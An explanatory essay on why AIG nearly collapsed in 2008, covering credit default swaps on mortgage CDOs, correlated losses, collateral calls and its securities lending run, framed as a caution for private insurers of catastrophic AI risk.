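# AIG in 2008 and the danger of private insurers for catastrophic AI risk

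## What did AIG sell, and why are correlated losses hard to insure?

American International Group (AIG) is a US insurer that in 2008 was the largest insurance organization in the world, with about $1 trillion in assets. On 16 September 2008 it was a day away from running out of cash. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, an arm of the US central bank, offered it an $85 billion credit line, which AIG's board accepted that evening. Government support later grew to as much as $182.3 billion. Two bets on US housing had failed together. In the business that looks more like insurance, AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage-related debt. In the other, securities lending, it had lent out bonds belonging to its life insurance companies in return for cash and put much of that cash into mortgage securities.

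### A large insurer with a small trading unit

AIG had four lines of business. General insurance covered property and casualty risks. Life insurance and retirement services was the largest line, with $613 billion of the group's $1.06 trillion in assets at the end of 2007. Asset management advised investors and ran a private bank. Financial services combined aircraft leasing, consumer lending and a capital markets division. The economists McDonald and Paulson (2015) remark in *AIG in Hindsight* that nothing in that list makes it obvious why falling house prices would threaten the company.

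AIG Financial Products, part of AIG's financial services business, dealt in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. AIG set up the unit in 1987, and it ran large operations in London. It was small compared with the rest of AIG. Insurance brought in nearly 90 percent of the group's net revenue from 2004 to 2006, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), a review of the bailout for Congress. The unit's operating income in 2006 was $949 million, about 7 percent of what the whole group earned.

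AIG Financial Products' main asset was its parent's guarantee, which meant that customers were relying on AIG itself to pay. AIG held the top credit rating, AAA, from Standard & Poor's from 1983 until 2005, and very few financial companies could match it. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report on the crisis, quotes Gene Park, a managing director in the unit, who said the sales pitch was that nobody wants "disaster protection from someone who is not going to be around." The guarantee also exposed the whole group to the unit's losses, yet the state regulators who supervised AIG's US insurance companies had no authority over the unit.

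### From mortgages to credit default swaps

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 home loans of $200,000 each. It sells them to a separate legal entity, which pays for them by issuing $200 million of bonds, called mortgage-backed securities. The entity then passes the homeowners' payments on to the bondholders. If five borrowers default and each foreclosure recovers half the loan, the pool loses $500,000, or a quarter of 1 percent. An investor who owned only one of those five loans would have lost half the amount lent.

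Most such pools issue several classes of bond, or tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Derivatives and Mortgage-Related Credit Derivatives* (2010) describes an early deal that JPMorgan arranged for another bank. That bank kept the first 1.5 percent of losses on its portfolio, outside investors took losses from there up to 7 percent, and JPMorgan bore the rest. On a portfolio of $1 billion, the layers would be $15 million, $55 million and $930 million. A 5 percent loss wipes out the bottom layer and takes $35 million from the middle one, while the top layer loses nothing. Even a 10 percent loss costs the top layer only $30 million, about 3 percent of its size. A top layer like this is called super-senior because it ranks above a tranche already rated AAA. AIG sold most of its protection on such layers.

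A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debts of any sort, sliced in the same way. In the CDOs that hurt AIG, much of the pool consisted of tranches of mortgage-backed securities, often the lower-rated ones, which had been hard to sell on their own. Bankers pooled these tranches, sliced the pool again, and obtained AAA ratings for most of the result.

A hypothetical CDO shows what the second slicing does. It holds 100 tranches, one from each of 100 mortgage pools, and each tranche absorbs its pool's losses between 5 and 8 percent. The CDO's super-senior layer starts to lose money once the CDO has lost 30 percent.

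- If 10 of the mortgage pools do terribly and the other 90 do fine, the CDO loses at most 10 percent and the super-senior layer loses nothing.
- If all 100 pools lose 6.5 percent, every tranche in the CDO loses half its value. The CDO is down 50 percent, and the super-senior layer is down by about 29 percent.
- If all 100 pools lose 8 percent, the super-senior layer is worthless.

So the top of a CDO was safe against severe losses in a few places but badly exposed to moderate losses everywhere. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the rating agencies believed that if one mortgage security went bad, another was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

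AIG sold credit default swaps (CDSs), contracts in which the seller, for a regular fee, covers the buyer's loss if a borrower defaults on a bond or similar debt. A bank that holds $50 million of bonds might pay a seller $500,000 a year. If the bonds pay in full, the seller keeps the fees. If they default and are then worth $30 million, the seller pays the bank $20 million. The bank still bears some risk, because it depends on its counterparty, the other party to the contract, having the $20 million when it is due.

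McDonald and Paulson point out that selling a swap is economically the same as borrowing money to buy the bonds. They imagine a firm with $100 in assets and $90 in debts. The remaining $10 is its capital, the amount it owns beyond what it expects to owe, which absorbs unexpected losses. If the firm then sells a swap on $50 of mortgage securities, it carries the risk of $150 in assets on the same $10 of capital. A 20 percent loss on the securities would use up its capital. AIG had $96 billion of capital at the end of 2007. Counting its swaps in the same way raises its ratio of assets to capital at that time from 11 to about 16.

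### How a swap differs from an insurance policy

Credit default swaps were mostly insurance in economic substance, but not in law. Insurance law requires the buyer of a policy to have something to lose, so a homeowner can insure her own house against fire, but a stranger cannot insure it. The buyer of a swap needed no such stake. Ten investors could each buy protection on the same $50 million of bonds without owning any of them. A default that cost the bondholder $20 million would then cost the sellers of protection $200 million.

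Regulators require an insurer to set aside a reserve against claims when it sells a policy. No such rule covered swaps, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIG Financial Products made no provision for a fall in the value of the debt it was protecting.

The difference between insurance and AIG's swaps that mattered most in September 2008 was when the seller had to pay. An insurer pays after a loss, but many of AIG's swaps required it to hand over cash well before any default if it received a collateral call. A collateral call is a demand that one party to a contract deliver cash or securities because the contract has moved against it. Suppose a swap covers $100 million of debt and the buyer has agreed to leave the first $4 million of exposure unsecured. If the market price of the debt drops to $90 million, the seller must deliver $6 million, even if every payment on the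 debt has arrived on time. The buyer holds that money as security and returns it if the price recovers. MBIA and Ambac, specialist bond insurers that competed with AIG for this business, could not agree to such terms because insurance rules forbade them to pay before an actual loss.

The Commission emphasized these differences. In a passage quoted by Insurance Journal (2011), it argued that if regulators had treated the swaps as insurance, AIG would have had to hold adequate reserves and could not have promised collateral or sold protection to speculators. The argument is probably right about the cash shortage but less convincing about the losses. Ambac and MBIA operated under insurance rules, yet the Commission lists them with AIG among the firms that lost most on CDOs. The rules spared them the early collateral calls but did not stop them from guaranteeing a lot of debt that went bad all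 at once.

### Why pooling works, and when it stops working

Insurers rely on combining many uncertain losses into one fairly predictable average. A policy with a 2 percent chance each year of a $100,000 claim has an expected annual claim of $2,000. But the standard deviation (the usual measure of how far results stray from the average) is $14,000, so no insurer could sensibly sell just one such policy for $2,500. If an insurer sells 10,000 of them to people whose losses are independent, the standard deviation of the average claim falls to $140, and the average will almost always be within a few hundred dollars of $2,000.

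The calculation changes if the misfortunes are connected. Let there be n equal risks, each with variance s² (the standard deviation squared), and let r be the correlation between any two of them, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they move in lockstep. The variance of the total loss is then the sum of n terms of s², one for each risk, and n(n − 1) terms of r·s², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

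s² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

As n grows, the 1/n terms vanish and the variance falls to r·s². It does not fall to zero unless r is zero. For the policy above, the standard deviation of the average claim comes out as follows:

| Number of policies | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| 100 | $1,400 | $1,975 | $4,622 | $7,757 |
| 10,000 | $140 | $1,407 | $4,429 | $7,669 |
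| No limit | $0 | $1,400 | $4,427 | $7,668 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to detect in most data, but it makes the 10,000-policy book ten times as volatile as it would be if the policies were unrelated. At 0.1, growing from 100 policies to 10,000 barely reduces volatility relative to expected claims. With expected claims of $20 million, an insurer that wanted capital equal to three standard deviations would need $4.2 million if the policies were unrelated and about $133 million if the correlation were 0.1.

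Even $133 million may be far too little, because variance doesn't determine how large the worst losses can be. A correlation of 0.1 can come from a rare shared shock. Suppose about 1.6 percent of the policies produce a claim in 99 years out of 100, and about 46 percent do in the other year. The long-run claim rate is still 2 percent. In a normal year the insurer takes in $20 million (ignoring any profit margin) and pays out about $16 million. In the bad year it pays about $460 million, which is 23 years of premiums. This small chance of a very large loss is called tail risk, and it is hard for an insurer to detect from its own records. An insurer with 20 years of records would most likely have seen only normal years, and might reasonably have concluded that it was charging too much.

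For mortgages, the shared shock was a national fall in house prices. Bundling loans from many regions did protect against local slumps. Lawrence Lindsey, a former Federal Reserve governor, says in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Securitization and Derivatives* that regulators had deliberately encouraged a national market so that a regional downturn would no longer sink that region's banks. But one investor's diversification only moves risk to another. "The system as a whole, though, cannot reduce the risk," Lindsey said. When prices fell, borrowers defaulted in large numbers wherever subprime and similar loans were common, and mortgage securities that were supposed to offset one another lost value together. The Commission reports that bank supervisors had recognized early on that CDOs and credit default swaps could concentrate risk instead of spreading it.

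Insurers can still cover correlated risks, but the premium has to pay for a large stock of capital that sits unused in most years, and selling more policies stops reducing the risk per policy.

### Running short of cash, and passing losses on

A firm can fail because it is illiquid, meaning it lacks cash when payment is due, or because it is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. Suppose a firm has $5 in cash, $95 in long-term bonds and $90 in debts. It is solvent, with $10 of capital, but if its creditors demand $20 tomorrow, it will be $15 short. If buyers offer only 60 cents on the dollar for its bonds, it must sell $25 of them to raise that $15, which wipes out its capital and leaves it on the edge of insolvency. Doubts about solvency can also cause a cash shortage, since creditors who suspect that a firm is insolvent are the most likely to ask for their money. Whether AIG was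 illiquid or insolvent is still debated, and McDonald and Paulson conclude that both problems were real.

A large loss at one firm endangers others only if there is a channel for contagion, which is the spread of losses or lost confidence between firms. When an insurer pays $10 billion in hurricane claims out of its own capital, its policyholders get their money and its shareholders bear the cost. An unpaid claim is one channel for contagion. Suppose a bank with $1,000 in assets and $50 of capital loses $5 because the firm that sold it protection has failed. The bank can absorb the loss, but to return to its old ratio of assets to capital, 20 to 1, it has to shrink to $900 in assets by selling $95 of them. If other banks are doing the same, their sales push prices down and cause losses at firms that never dealt with the failed seller. The bank has also lost its protection on whatever debt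 the swap covered.

Financial trouble can also spread through ignorance, because lenders who cannot tell which firms are exposed may stop lending to all of them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed the panic of September 2008 on opaque balance sheets and tangled connections among large institutions.

An insurer of AI developers and the businesses that use their systems could face the same kind of correlated losses, because many of its customers may depend on the same few models and one flaw could harm them all at once. Could such an insurer build up losses the way AIG did? If it failed, would the damage spread beyond its owners and policyholders to other firms?

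## Why did AIG take on so much mortgage risk for so little pay?

By the end of 2007 AIG had sold credit default swaps on $527 billion of debt. Only $78 billion of that debt was multi-sector CDOs, which were supposed to hold many kinds of debt but were heavily concentrated in mortgages. The swaps on these CDOs caused nearly all the damage. The table combines AIG's breakdown, as McDonald and Paulson report it, with loss figures from them and the Congressional Oversight Panel.

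| What the swaps covered | Amount | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | $230 billion | About 0.1 percent in 2008, together with prime mortgages |
| Prime residential mortgages | $149 billion | About 0.1 percent in 2008, together with corporate loans |
| Corporate debt | $70 billion | Less than a tenth of the unit's losses in 2007 and 2008 |
| Multi-sector CDOs | $78 billion | More than nine-tenths of the unit's losses in 2007 and 2008 |

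AIG sold $379 billion of swaps on corporate loans and prime mortgages, mainly to European banks that wanted to meet their capital requirements more cheaply. Under Basel I, the international capital standard then in force, a bank had to hold $8 of capital against $100 of corporate loans. If another regulated bank guaranteed the loans, the requirement fell to $1.60. AIG owned a French bank, Banque AIG, that could give such guarantees. Elias Habayeb, in the memorandum *Regulatory Capital Transactions*, explained that the old rules made a bank hold capital against a whole portfolio even where the risk of loss was remote. Basel II, the next version of the standard, fixed this, so AIG expected the banks to cancel their swaps after adopting it. The banks were mostly paying for a regulatory benefit, and AIG lost $379 million on these swaps in 2008.

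The CDO swaps carried much more risk. Their total had fallen slightly to $72 billion by September 2008, and $55 billion of that covered CDOs with some subprime exposure. AIG's chief executive told the Panel that 125 of the unit's roughly 44,000 contracts drove the losses.

Adirondack 2005-1, a $1.5 billion CDO that Goldman Sachs created, shows what AIG was covering. Almost 79 percent of the money was to go into residential mortgage securities. AIG sold protection on the two most senior tranches, totaling $1.338 billion, or 88 percent of the deal. The $178 million of tranches below them would absorb the first losses, but once the CDO had lost about 12 percent, all further losses would fall on the tranches AIG covered.

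AIG received about 0.12 percent of the covered amount per year for taking this sort of risk, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. On $78 billion of coverage, that is about $94 million a year. McDonald and Paulson put AIG's eventual loss on the CDO swaps at more than $30 billion, or over 300 years of fees at that rate.

### How the position grew

AIG's AAA rating got it into the business. In 2005 Standard & Poor's gave only four other financial companies the same rating. McDonald and Paulson date AIG's first multi-sector CDO swaps to 2003, while the Congressional Oversight Panel puts the first one in 2004.

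Standard & Poor's cut AIG's AAA rating by one notch in March 2005, after auditors found that the company had manipulated its earnings, and by another notch in June. AIG still issued more than half of all its credit default swaps after these downgrades. Maurice Greenberg, whom the board had forced out as chief executive that spring, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the logical response would have been to leave the business or shrink it. The Panel's staff found no evidence that he had pressed for this at the time, although he was still a large shareholder.

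Some people at AIG Financial Products became worried in 2005. Andrew Forster, who ran the unit's asset desk from London, recalled asking that July whether the unit should look harder at CDOs with many interest-only loans, borrowers with low credit scores, or heavy concentrations in particular regions (Forster 2010, *Testimony of Andrew Forster Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*). Over several months of discussion, the main concern was that lenders were lowering their standards for new mortgages. In December 2005 the unit reportedly decided to stop making new commitments. It had about $80 billion of them by then, and it still completed deals that were already in the pipeline.

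The decision applied only to new business. AIG put on some small hedges in 2006, but never enough to offset much of the book, and according to Habayeb's testimony to Congress it did not act to shrink the old positions until the summer of 2008. Forster's explanation is that the unit considered losses so unlikely that hedging would have contradicted the analysis on which the whole business rested. This is a strange position to end up in. If lending standards were bad enough to make new deals unattractive, defaults on the new loans could push down house prices and hurt the older loans too. (Meanwhile, AIG's securities lending business was buying mortgage securities faster than before.)

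AIG's risk could still grow after it stopped selling new swaps. Many of the CDOs were actively managed, so a manager could replace mortgages that borrowers had repaid or defaulted on with newer ones, including the very poor loans of 2006 and 2007. In December 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran AIG Financial Products, told investors that AIG had "limited exposure" to subprime mortgages because it had largely stopped writing the swaps. According to Insurance Journal's *AIG Filing Casts Doubt on ‘Limited Exposure’ Claim* (2010), the later release of the list of insured securities raised questions about that statement.

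I would be wrong to blame the managers for most of the loss, though.

About 26 percent of the book contained securities from 2006 and 2007. Only 37 percent of that portion, or roughly a tenth of the book, had exposure to subprime mortgages or to Alt-A mortgages, which rank between prime and subprime. Most of AIG's exposure was to mortgages from 2005 and earlier, which it had examined and chosen to cover.

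### What the model measured

AIG decided how much risk to take with the help of a model built by Gary Gorton, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania who worked for AIG Financial Products as a consultant. Cassano (2010) testified that Gorton and the unit's analysts used it to set each deal's attachment point, the level of losses at which AIG's protection would begin. Forster describes the procedure:

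- The unit obtained a list of every security in the CDO and the ratings that Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch had given them.
- It lowered some of those ratings and assumed that investors would recover unusually little after a default.
- It applied default rates from a hypothetical recession worse than any since the Second World War.
- It worked out how thick the lower tranches had to be to absorb the resulting losses, and then added a further cushion.

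An early version of McDonald and Paulson's paper cites auditors' documents on the standard AIG aimed to meet. The model had to show with 99.85 percent confidence that AIG would lose nothing, even in a scenario centered on the worst postwar recession.

A confidence level for one deal is a poor guide to the risk of a portfolio, even when it is as high as 99.85 percent. Suppose that figure applied separately to each of AIG's roughly 117 deals of this kind. If the deals were independent, the chance of a loss on at least one would be about 16 percent, and losses on several at once would be very unlikely. If they all depended on the same thing, the chance of any loss would be only 0.15 percent, but the loss would hit every deal. The second case looks safer if one counts only how often losses occur, but its losses could destroy the company.

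The stress tests also started from the agencies' ratings, and the agencies thought mortgage securities were unlikely to fail together. The tests made each bond somewhat riskier, which is a poor substitute for considering what could hurt all of them. Forster lists lower ratings, lower recoveries and a severe recession among the model's assumptions, but he doesn't mention a nationwide fall in house prices.

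The model also ignored market prices. It estimated the chance of default, and Forster says it did not measure what the super-senior tranches would sell for. The Congressional Oversight Panel found that AIG's models therefore missed the collateral AIG would owe if prices fell, and the effect of those payments on its credit rating. AIG's first loss from a default on these swaps came in the last quarter of 2008, after the rescue, and was only $15 million.

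The *Hank Greenberg Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, a defense of the former chief executive's record, says that most credit default swaps had to pass a review by AIG's chief credit officer and that auditors and consultants examined the unit's business. Cassano also testified that every deal needed the parent company's approval. But the approval memos that Forster describes contained the agencies' ratings and the results of Gorton's model, so a reviewer who relied on the memos would have had little chance of catching an error that the ratings and the model shared.

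### The same average, a very different top layer

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans of $1 million each, and each loan has a 10 percent chance of defaulting in a given year. For simplicity, assume a loan that defaults pays nothing. Lower tranches absorb the losses from the first 30 defaults, and a seller of protection covers any further losses, up to $70 million.

If the loans are independent, the pool will usually have around 10 defaults, and the chance of more than 30 is about six in a billion. A seller could charge almost nothing and still expect a profit.

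Now suppose the loans all depend on house prices. In 95 years out of 100, each loan has a 7 percent chance of default, and in the other five years each has a 67 percent chance. The average is still 10 percent, since 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 67 = 10. But the top layer now takes losses in 5 percent of years, about eight million times as often as before.

| | Independent loans | Loans with a shared bad year |
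|---|---|---|
| Average default rate | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Chance of more than 30 defaults | About 6 in a billion | 5 percent |
| Average loss to the top layer when a bad year comes | Not applicable | $37 million |
| Fee needed to break even | Almost zero | $1.85 million a year |

An analyst who studied the loans one at a time could not tell the two pools apart. At AIG's rate of 0.12 percent, the seller would collect $84,000 a year, less than a twentieth of what it needs. Yet the seller would have a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a claim and looking very profitable.

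In *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (2009), the finance scholars Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford argued that many structured securities resemble the top layer in the second pool. These securities rarely default, but when they do, the whole economy is doing badly. Investors normally demand extra pay for the risk of losses that come when their other assets are also falling. A credit rating doesn't reflect that timing; it mostly reflects the likelihood of default or the expected loss. Coval, Jurek and Stafford found that senior tranches paid far less than other investments with a similar pattern of losses, such as positions in stock options that lose money only in a crash. They attributed the low pay to rating agencies that certified the tranches as safe and to the many investors who accepted the ratings without question.

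The timing is even worse for a seller of protection than for an ordinary investor, because the seller has to find the money to pay claims just when its own investments have lost value and nobody wants to lend to it.

### Why a seller might charge too little on purpose

Even a seller that understood the risk perfectly might charge too little, because its owners don't bear the whole loss.

Suppose the seller in the example has only $10 million of capital. In a bad year it owes $37 million, pays $10 million and fails, leaving its customers to bear the other $27 million. The owners lose $10 million in 5 percent of years, or $500,000 a year on average. Any annual fee above $500,000 is therefore profitable for them, even though paying every claim in full would cost an average of $1.85 million a year. A competitor with enough capital to pay in full would have to charge more than three times as much,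 and would lose customers to the weaker firm unless those customers checked which sellers could pay.

In a 2010 paper, the economist James Thompson analyzed a related problem, whether buyers of financial protection should worry about the seller. In his model, the seller can invest its fees in assets that it can quickly turn into cash, or in assets that pay more but may not be available when a claim arrives. The safer a risk appears, the more attractive the higher return becomes, so the seller prepares less and the buyer gets weaker protection than it wanted. Thompson also found a partial remedy. If a bank passes off risky loans as safe, the seller prepares less for a claim, and the bank suffers if the loans default. Fear of an unpaid claim can therefore push the bank to be honest about the loans.

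Pay at AIG's London unit rewarded volume. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that the unit's bonus pool was a share of new earnings and that Cassano allocated it each year. His own pay was sometimes twice that of the parent company's chief executive. Fees counted as earnings immediately, years before the losses came.

However, there is fairly strong evidence that AIG's staff believed the swaps were safe. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of similar tranches on their own books. Gorton told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that it "seemed kind of odd" that the market carried on after AIG had pulled back. The unit's executives kept defending the swaps long after they stopped selling them. I think that AIG mostly misjudged the risk, and that its incentives gave people little reason to look for the error.

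The Congressional Oversight Panel noticed that AIG treated the risk as practically nonexistent even though its customers were paying to get rid of it, which should have prompted more doubt.

### Borrowing without a loan

AIG could take this risk without putting up money because selling a swap amounts to borrowing to buy the debt. In McDonald and Paulson's example, an investor borrows $50 for a year at 5 percent interest and buys $50 of risky bonds that pay 15 percent. If the bonds pay in full, the investor receives $57.50, repays $52.50 and keeps $5. If the bonds turn out to be worth only $30, the investor still owes $52.50 and loses $22.50. Someone who sells a swap on the same bonds for a $5 fee faces the same gains and losses without taking out a loan.

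Counting all $527 billion of swaps this way raises AIG's ratio of assets to capital from about 11 to 16.6. The higher ratio somewhat overstates the danger, because it includes $379 billion of capital-relief swaps, which lost very little. Without them, the ratio is about 12.6. AIG's CDO swaps were more worrying, because they alone equaled 81 percent of its capital and all depended on US property.

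AIG's unit faced no capital requirement on the trade, so the fee looked like pure profit. If the unit had needed to hold even $2 of capital for every $100 it covered, a fee of 12 cents would have been a 6 percent return on that capital, before any costs or losses.

Outsiders had trouble seeing AIG's swap position because accounting conventions kept it off the face of the company's balance sheet. In its 2006 annual report, AIG disclosed $483.6 billion in credit default swaps but did not say what they covered. The abbreviation "CDO" appears twice in that report and 93 times in the next one. AIG first told the public about its multi-sector CDO swaps on an earnings call on 9 August 2007, when the mortgage market was already in trouble.

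### Were the assets "money good"?

Cassano often described the CDOs that AIG had insured as "money good," meaning that they would eventually pay in full regardless of their market price. On the August 2007 call he said it was hard to imagine AIG "losing $1 in any of those transactions." He still held this view in 2010. The Lowy Institute's *New data how global financial crisis began* quotes his testimony that there would have been "few, if any, realized losses" if the rescue had not ended the contracts early.

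This belief affected what AIG told investors. In December 2007 Cassano told them that the super-senior swaps had lost an estimated $1.5 billion in market value. According to the *AIG Statement Summary* (2010), one of the calculations behind that estimate included two favorable adjustments that AIG did not disclose. The larger, worth $3.6 billion, reflected a supposed difference in value between a swap and the bond it covered. Without the adjustments, the estimate would have been $5.9 billion. AIG reported $11.5 billion in swap losses for the full year, and its auditor found a material weakness in how the company valued the swaps.

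A fall in market value does not by itself disprove Cassano's claim, since panicked investors can push a sound bond's price too low. McDonald and Paulson so looked at write-downs, which are permanent reductions in the amount a security will repay. The insured CDOs had suffered almost no write-downs when the New York Fed arranged to buy them in late 2008. By October 2014, 59 percent of the CDO securities had been written down, and the total had reached $9.9 billion, or 12 percent of their original value. Among the mortgage securities that AIG bought through securities lending, 36 percent had been written down, and the total was 5.1 percent of original value. About a third of the principal was still outstanding, so the losses could have grown further.

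Cassano was partly right about prices. The Fed's vehicle paid about 47 cents per dollar of face value for the CDOs and earned a total return of 35 percent by the time it sold them, mainly in 2012. Some of that return was a reward for taking risk, but prices in late 2008 may well have been too low. Still, the CDOs fell far short of paying in full. The vehicle collected about 64 cents per dollar of face value, counting interest, repayments and the final sale.

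The write-downs are also large compared with the fees AIG earned. A 12 percent loss equals 100 years of fees at 0.12 percent a year. Even if AIG had never faced a collateral call and had held every swap to the end, it would almost certainly have lost money.

### Was AIG's housing bet unusual?

McDonald and Paulson compared AIG's exposure to real estate at the end of 2007 with that of three large banks and another insurer, MetLife. They included AIG's swaps on mortgages and CDOs, as well as the banks' off-balance-sheet vehicles that financed property debt.

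| | Real estate exposure | Share of adjusted assets | Exposure relative to capital | Adjusted assets relative to capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | $380 billion | 24 percent | 397 percent | 16.6 |
| Citigroup | $475 billion | 21 percent | 418 percent | 20.1 |
| Bank of America | $569 billion | 32 percent | 388 percent | 12.1 |
| JPMorgan Chase | $202 billion | 12 percent | 164 percent | 13.2 |
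| MetLife | $118 billion | 21 percent | 334 percent | 15.9 |

AIG looks much like Citigroup and Bank of America, which also needed a great deal of government support. McDonald and Paulson acknowledge that the comparison is crude because it ignores the quality of the assets and assumes that the other firms had no net position in credit default swaps. Quality matters a lot because AIG's total includes $149 billion of swaps on prime mortgages, which barely lost anything. Without them, AIG's exposure falls to about 241 percent of capital, well below that of MetLife, which did not come close to collapse.

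AIG's losses came from a narrower bet on the top layers of CDOs, so the overall size of its housing exposure doesn't explain why it failed. Other firms had made that bet too. In 2007 Citigroup and Merrill Lynch reported losses of about $18 billion and $17 billion on their subprime CDOs, more than AIG's $11.5 billion. But many of AIG's swaps required it to hand over more cash when a CDO's price fell, which a firm that owned the CDO outright didn't have to do.

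## How did falling mortgage prices become a cash shortage?

AIG negotiated its collateral terms with each buyer separately, so the same fall in a CDO's price could cost it a lot of cash under one contract and nothing under another. Some contracts never required collateral. Most set a threshold, which is the fall in value that the buyer would tolerate before AIG had to hand anything over. McDonald and Paulson describe the terms of three buyers in December 2007:

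| Buyer | Number of swaps | Amount covered | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 44 | $17.09 billion | 4 percent, as long as AIG Financial Products kept a rating in the AA range |
| Société Générale | 38 | $18.64 billion | 8 percent, shrinking if the rating of either the unit or the CDO fell |
| Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) | 4 | $1.35 billion | Zero |

Suppose each buyer has protection on a CDO with a face value of $100 million. If the market value drops to $95 million, AIG owes RBS $5 million, Goldman $1 million and Société Générale nothing. At $90 million, it owes them $10 million, $6 million and $2 million.

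McDonald and Paulson point out that a loss AIG had not yet backed with collateral was in effect a loan from the buyer. On these figures, Société Générale was willing to lend AIG about $1.5 billion without security, and Goldman about $680 million. But the size of the loan depended on AIG's credit rating. AIG's contracts contained rating triggers, terms that give one side new rights when the other side's rating falls. These let buyers withdraw the loan after a downgrade, just when AIG would find it hardest to borrow elsewhere.

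Other triggers let buyers end the contract. A confidential memo from two weeks before the rescue, *Liquidity and Access to the Primary Dealer Credit Facility* (Vincente, 2008), estimated that a one-notch downgrade by a single agency would end $4.6 billion of the CDO swaps. Ending a swap often meant that AIG had to buy the CDO at face value. In Vincente's example, AIG could have to pay $1,000 in cash for a security now worth $900, a loss of $100. AIG would then own the security but could hardly count on selling it.

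### Arguing over the price

These CDOs rarely traded, so both sides had to estimate what they were worth. Goldman made the first collateral call, for $1.8 billion, on 27 July 2007 and cut it to $1.2 billion less than a week later. AIG disputed both figures, but *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG* (Peirce, 2014) reports that AIG Financial Products had no valuation model of its own to set against Goldman's numbers. It also reports that executives at the parent company had not known that the collateral depended on the CDOs' market value.

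AIG argued that a frozen market had made prices misleadingly low. The Congressional Oversight Panel describes a "battle of the models" in which the two sides usually settled on an amount, partly because refusing to pay makes a seller of protection look insolvent. AIG's argument weakened in late 2007, when the rating agencies downgraded several of the CDOs and Citigroup and Merrill Lynch reported their own losses.

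Goldman Sachs later wrote that it had marked down its CDOs more conservatively than other firms did, and that it had bought protection elsewhere to cover the gap between what AIG paid and what it thought AIG owed. By the end of June 2008 Goldman had called for $7.5 billion on about $17 billion of swaps. With the 4 percent threshold added back, that implies the CDOs were worth roughly 52 cents on the dollar. This looks reasonable as a market price, since it is close to what the Fed's vehicle paid for AIG's CDOs late that year. The vehicle eventually collected more than it paid, but the collateral AIG owed depended only on the market price.

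### What one downgrade did

The amount of collateral AIG owed depended on the CDO's market value, the CDO's rating and AIG's own rating. When CDO prices fell, AIG reported losses and paid out cash. This made the agencies more likely to downgrade AIG, and a downgrade entitled the buyers to more cash.

The table uses figures from McDonald and Paulson to show how much collateral the buyers of CDO swaps had demanded and how much AIG had posted.

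| Date in 2008 | Goldman Sachs: called / posted | Société Générale: called / posted | All buyers: called / posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $7.5bn / $5.9bn | $1.9bn / $1.9bn | $15.8bn / $13.2bn | $2.5bn |
| 12 September | $9.0bn / $7.6bn | $4.3bn / $4.0bn | $23.4bn / $18.9bn | $4.5bn |
| 15 September | $10.1bn / $7.6bn | $9.8bn / $4.3bn | $32.0bn / $19.6bn | $12.4bn |
| 16 September | $10.1bn / $7.6bn | $9.8bn / $5.6bn | $33.9bn / $22.4bn | $11.4bn |

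AIG had kept up fairly well with collateral calls until Friday 12 September. On Monday the 15th, Standard & Poor's cut AIG's rating by three notches, and Moody's and Fitch cut theirs by two. Collateral calls rose by $8.6 billion, but AIG posted only about $650 million more, so the shortfall grew from $4.5 billion to $12.4 billion.

McDonald and Paulson attribute the jump to the rating triggers, but the thresholds in the table of contracts can explain only part of it. Société Générale's call rose by $5.5 billion, and removing an 8 percent threshold on $18.64 billion of swaps adds only about $1.5 billion. Other contract terms, or lower price estimates after Lehman Brothers failed that morning, must account for the rest.

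### The run on securities lending

AIG's life insurers lent out bonds, mainly corporate ones, and normally received $102 in cash for every $100 of bonds. Another AIG company invested the cash, paid the borrower a return on it, and split the rest of the earnings equally with the insurers. The arrangement is safe if the lender invests the cash in assets it can sell quickly at a predictable price.

At the end of 2007, AIG held 65 percent of the cash collateral from its bond loans in securities that were sensitive to house prices and mortgage defaults, 19 percent in corporate bonds, and only 16 percent in cash and other short-term investments. In an industry survey that McDonald and Paulson cite, the average lender had 33 percent in mortgage-backed and similar securities. AIG's bond loans grew from less than $30 billion at the end of 2003 to a peak of $88.4 billion in the third quarter of 2007.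 Nearly all of these loans lasted one month.

In December 2005, just as the swap unit was pulling back from subprime, the securities lending business raised its limit on asset-backed securities from 66 to 75 percent of the portfolio. Its managers knew about the worries over mortgage lending. According to Peirce, they compromised with AIG's credit committee by agreeing to buy only the highest-quality securities. This mostly meant those rated AAA, so the safeguard depended on the same agencies whose ratings the swap unit had used in its model.

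Borrowers had a reason to ask for their cash back before others did. Suppose ten borrowers have each handed over $10. The lender holds $16 in cash and $84 in bonds that would fetch only 80 cents on the dollar in a quick sale, so it can raise about $83. The first eight borrowers to ask get their $10 back, the ninth gets about $3 and the tenth gets nothing. If nobody asks and the bonds eventually pay in full, everyone gets paid.

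AIG's borrowers had some protection because they held AIG's bonds and could sell them if the cash didn't come back. But they had typically handed over slightly more cash than the bonds were worth, and in most of the states involved it was unclear whether they could sell the bonds promptly if regulators seized an AIG insurer. Many didn't particularly need the bonds and had mainly wanted a good return on their cash. They could leave by letting a one-month loan lapse, so even a small chance of trouble made leaving worthwhile.

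Robert Willumstad, who became AIG's chief executive in June 2008, said he had worried more about a run on securities lending than about the swaps. Borrowers of AIG's bonds could ask for their cash back because they had lost confidence in AIG or needed the money, whereas swap buyers could ask for more collateral only if a price or rating had changed.

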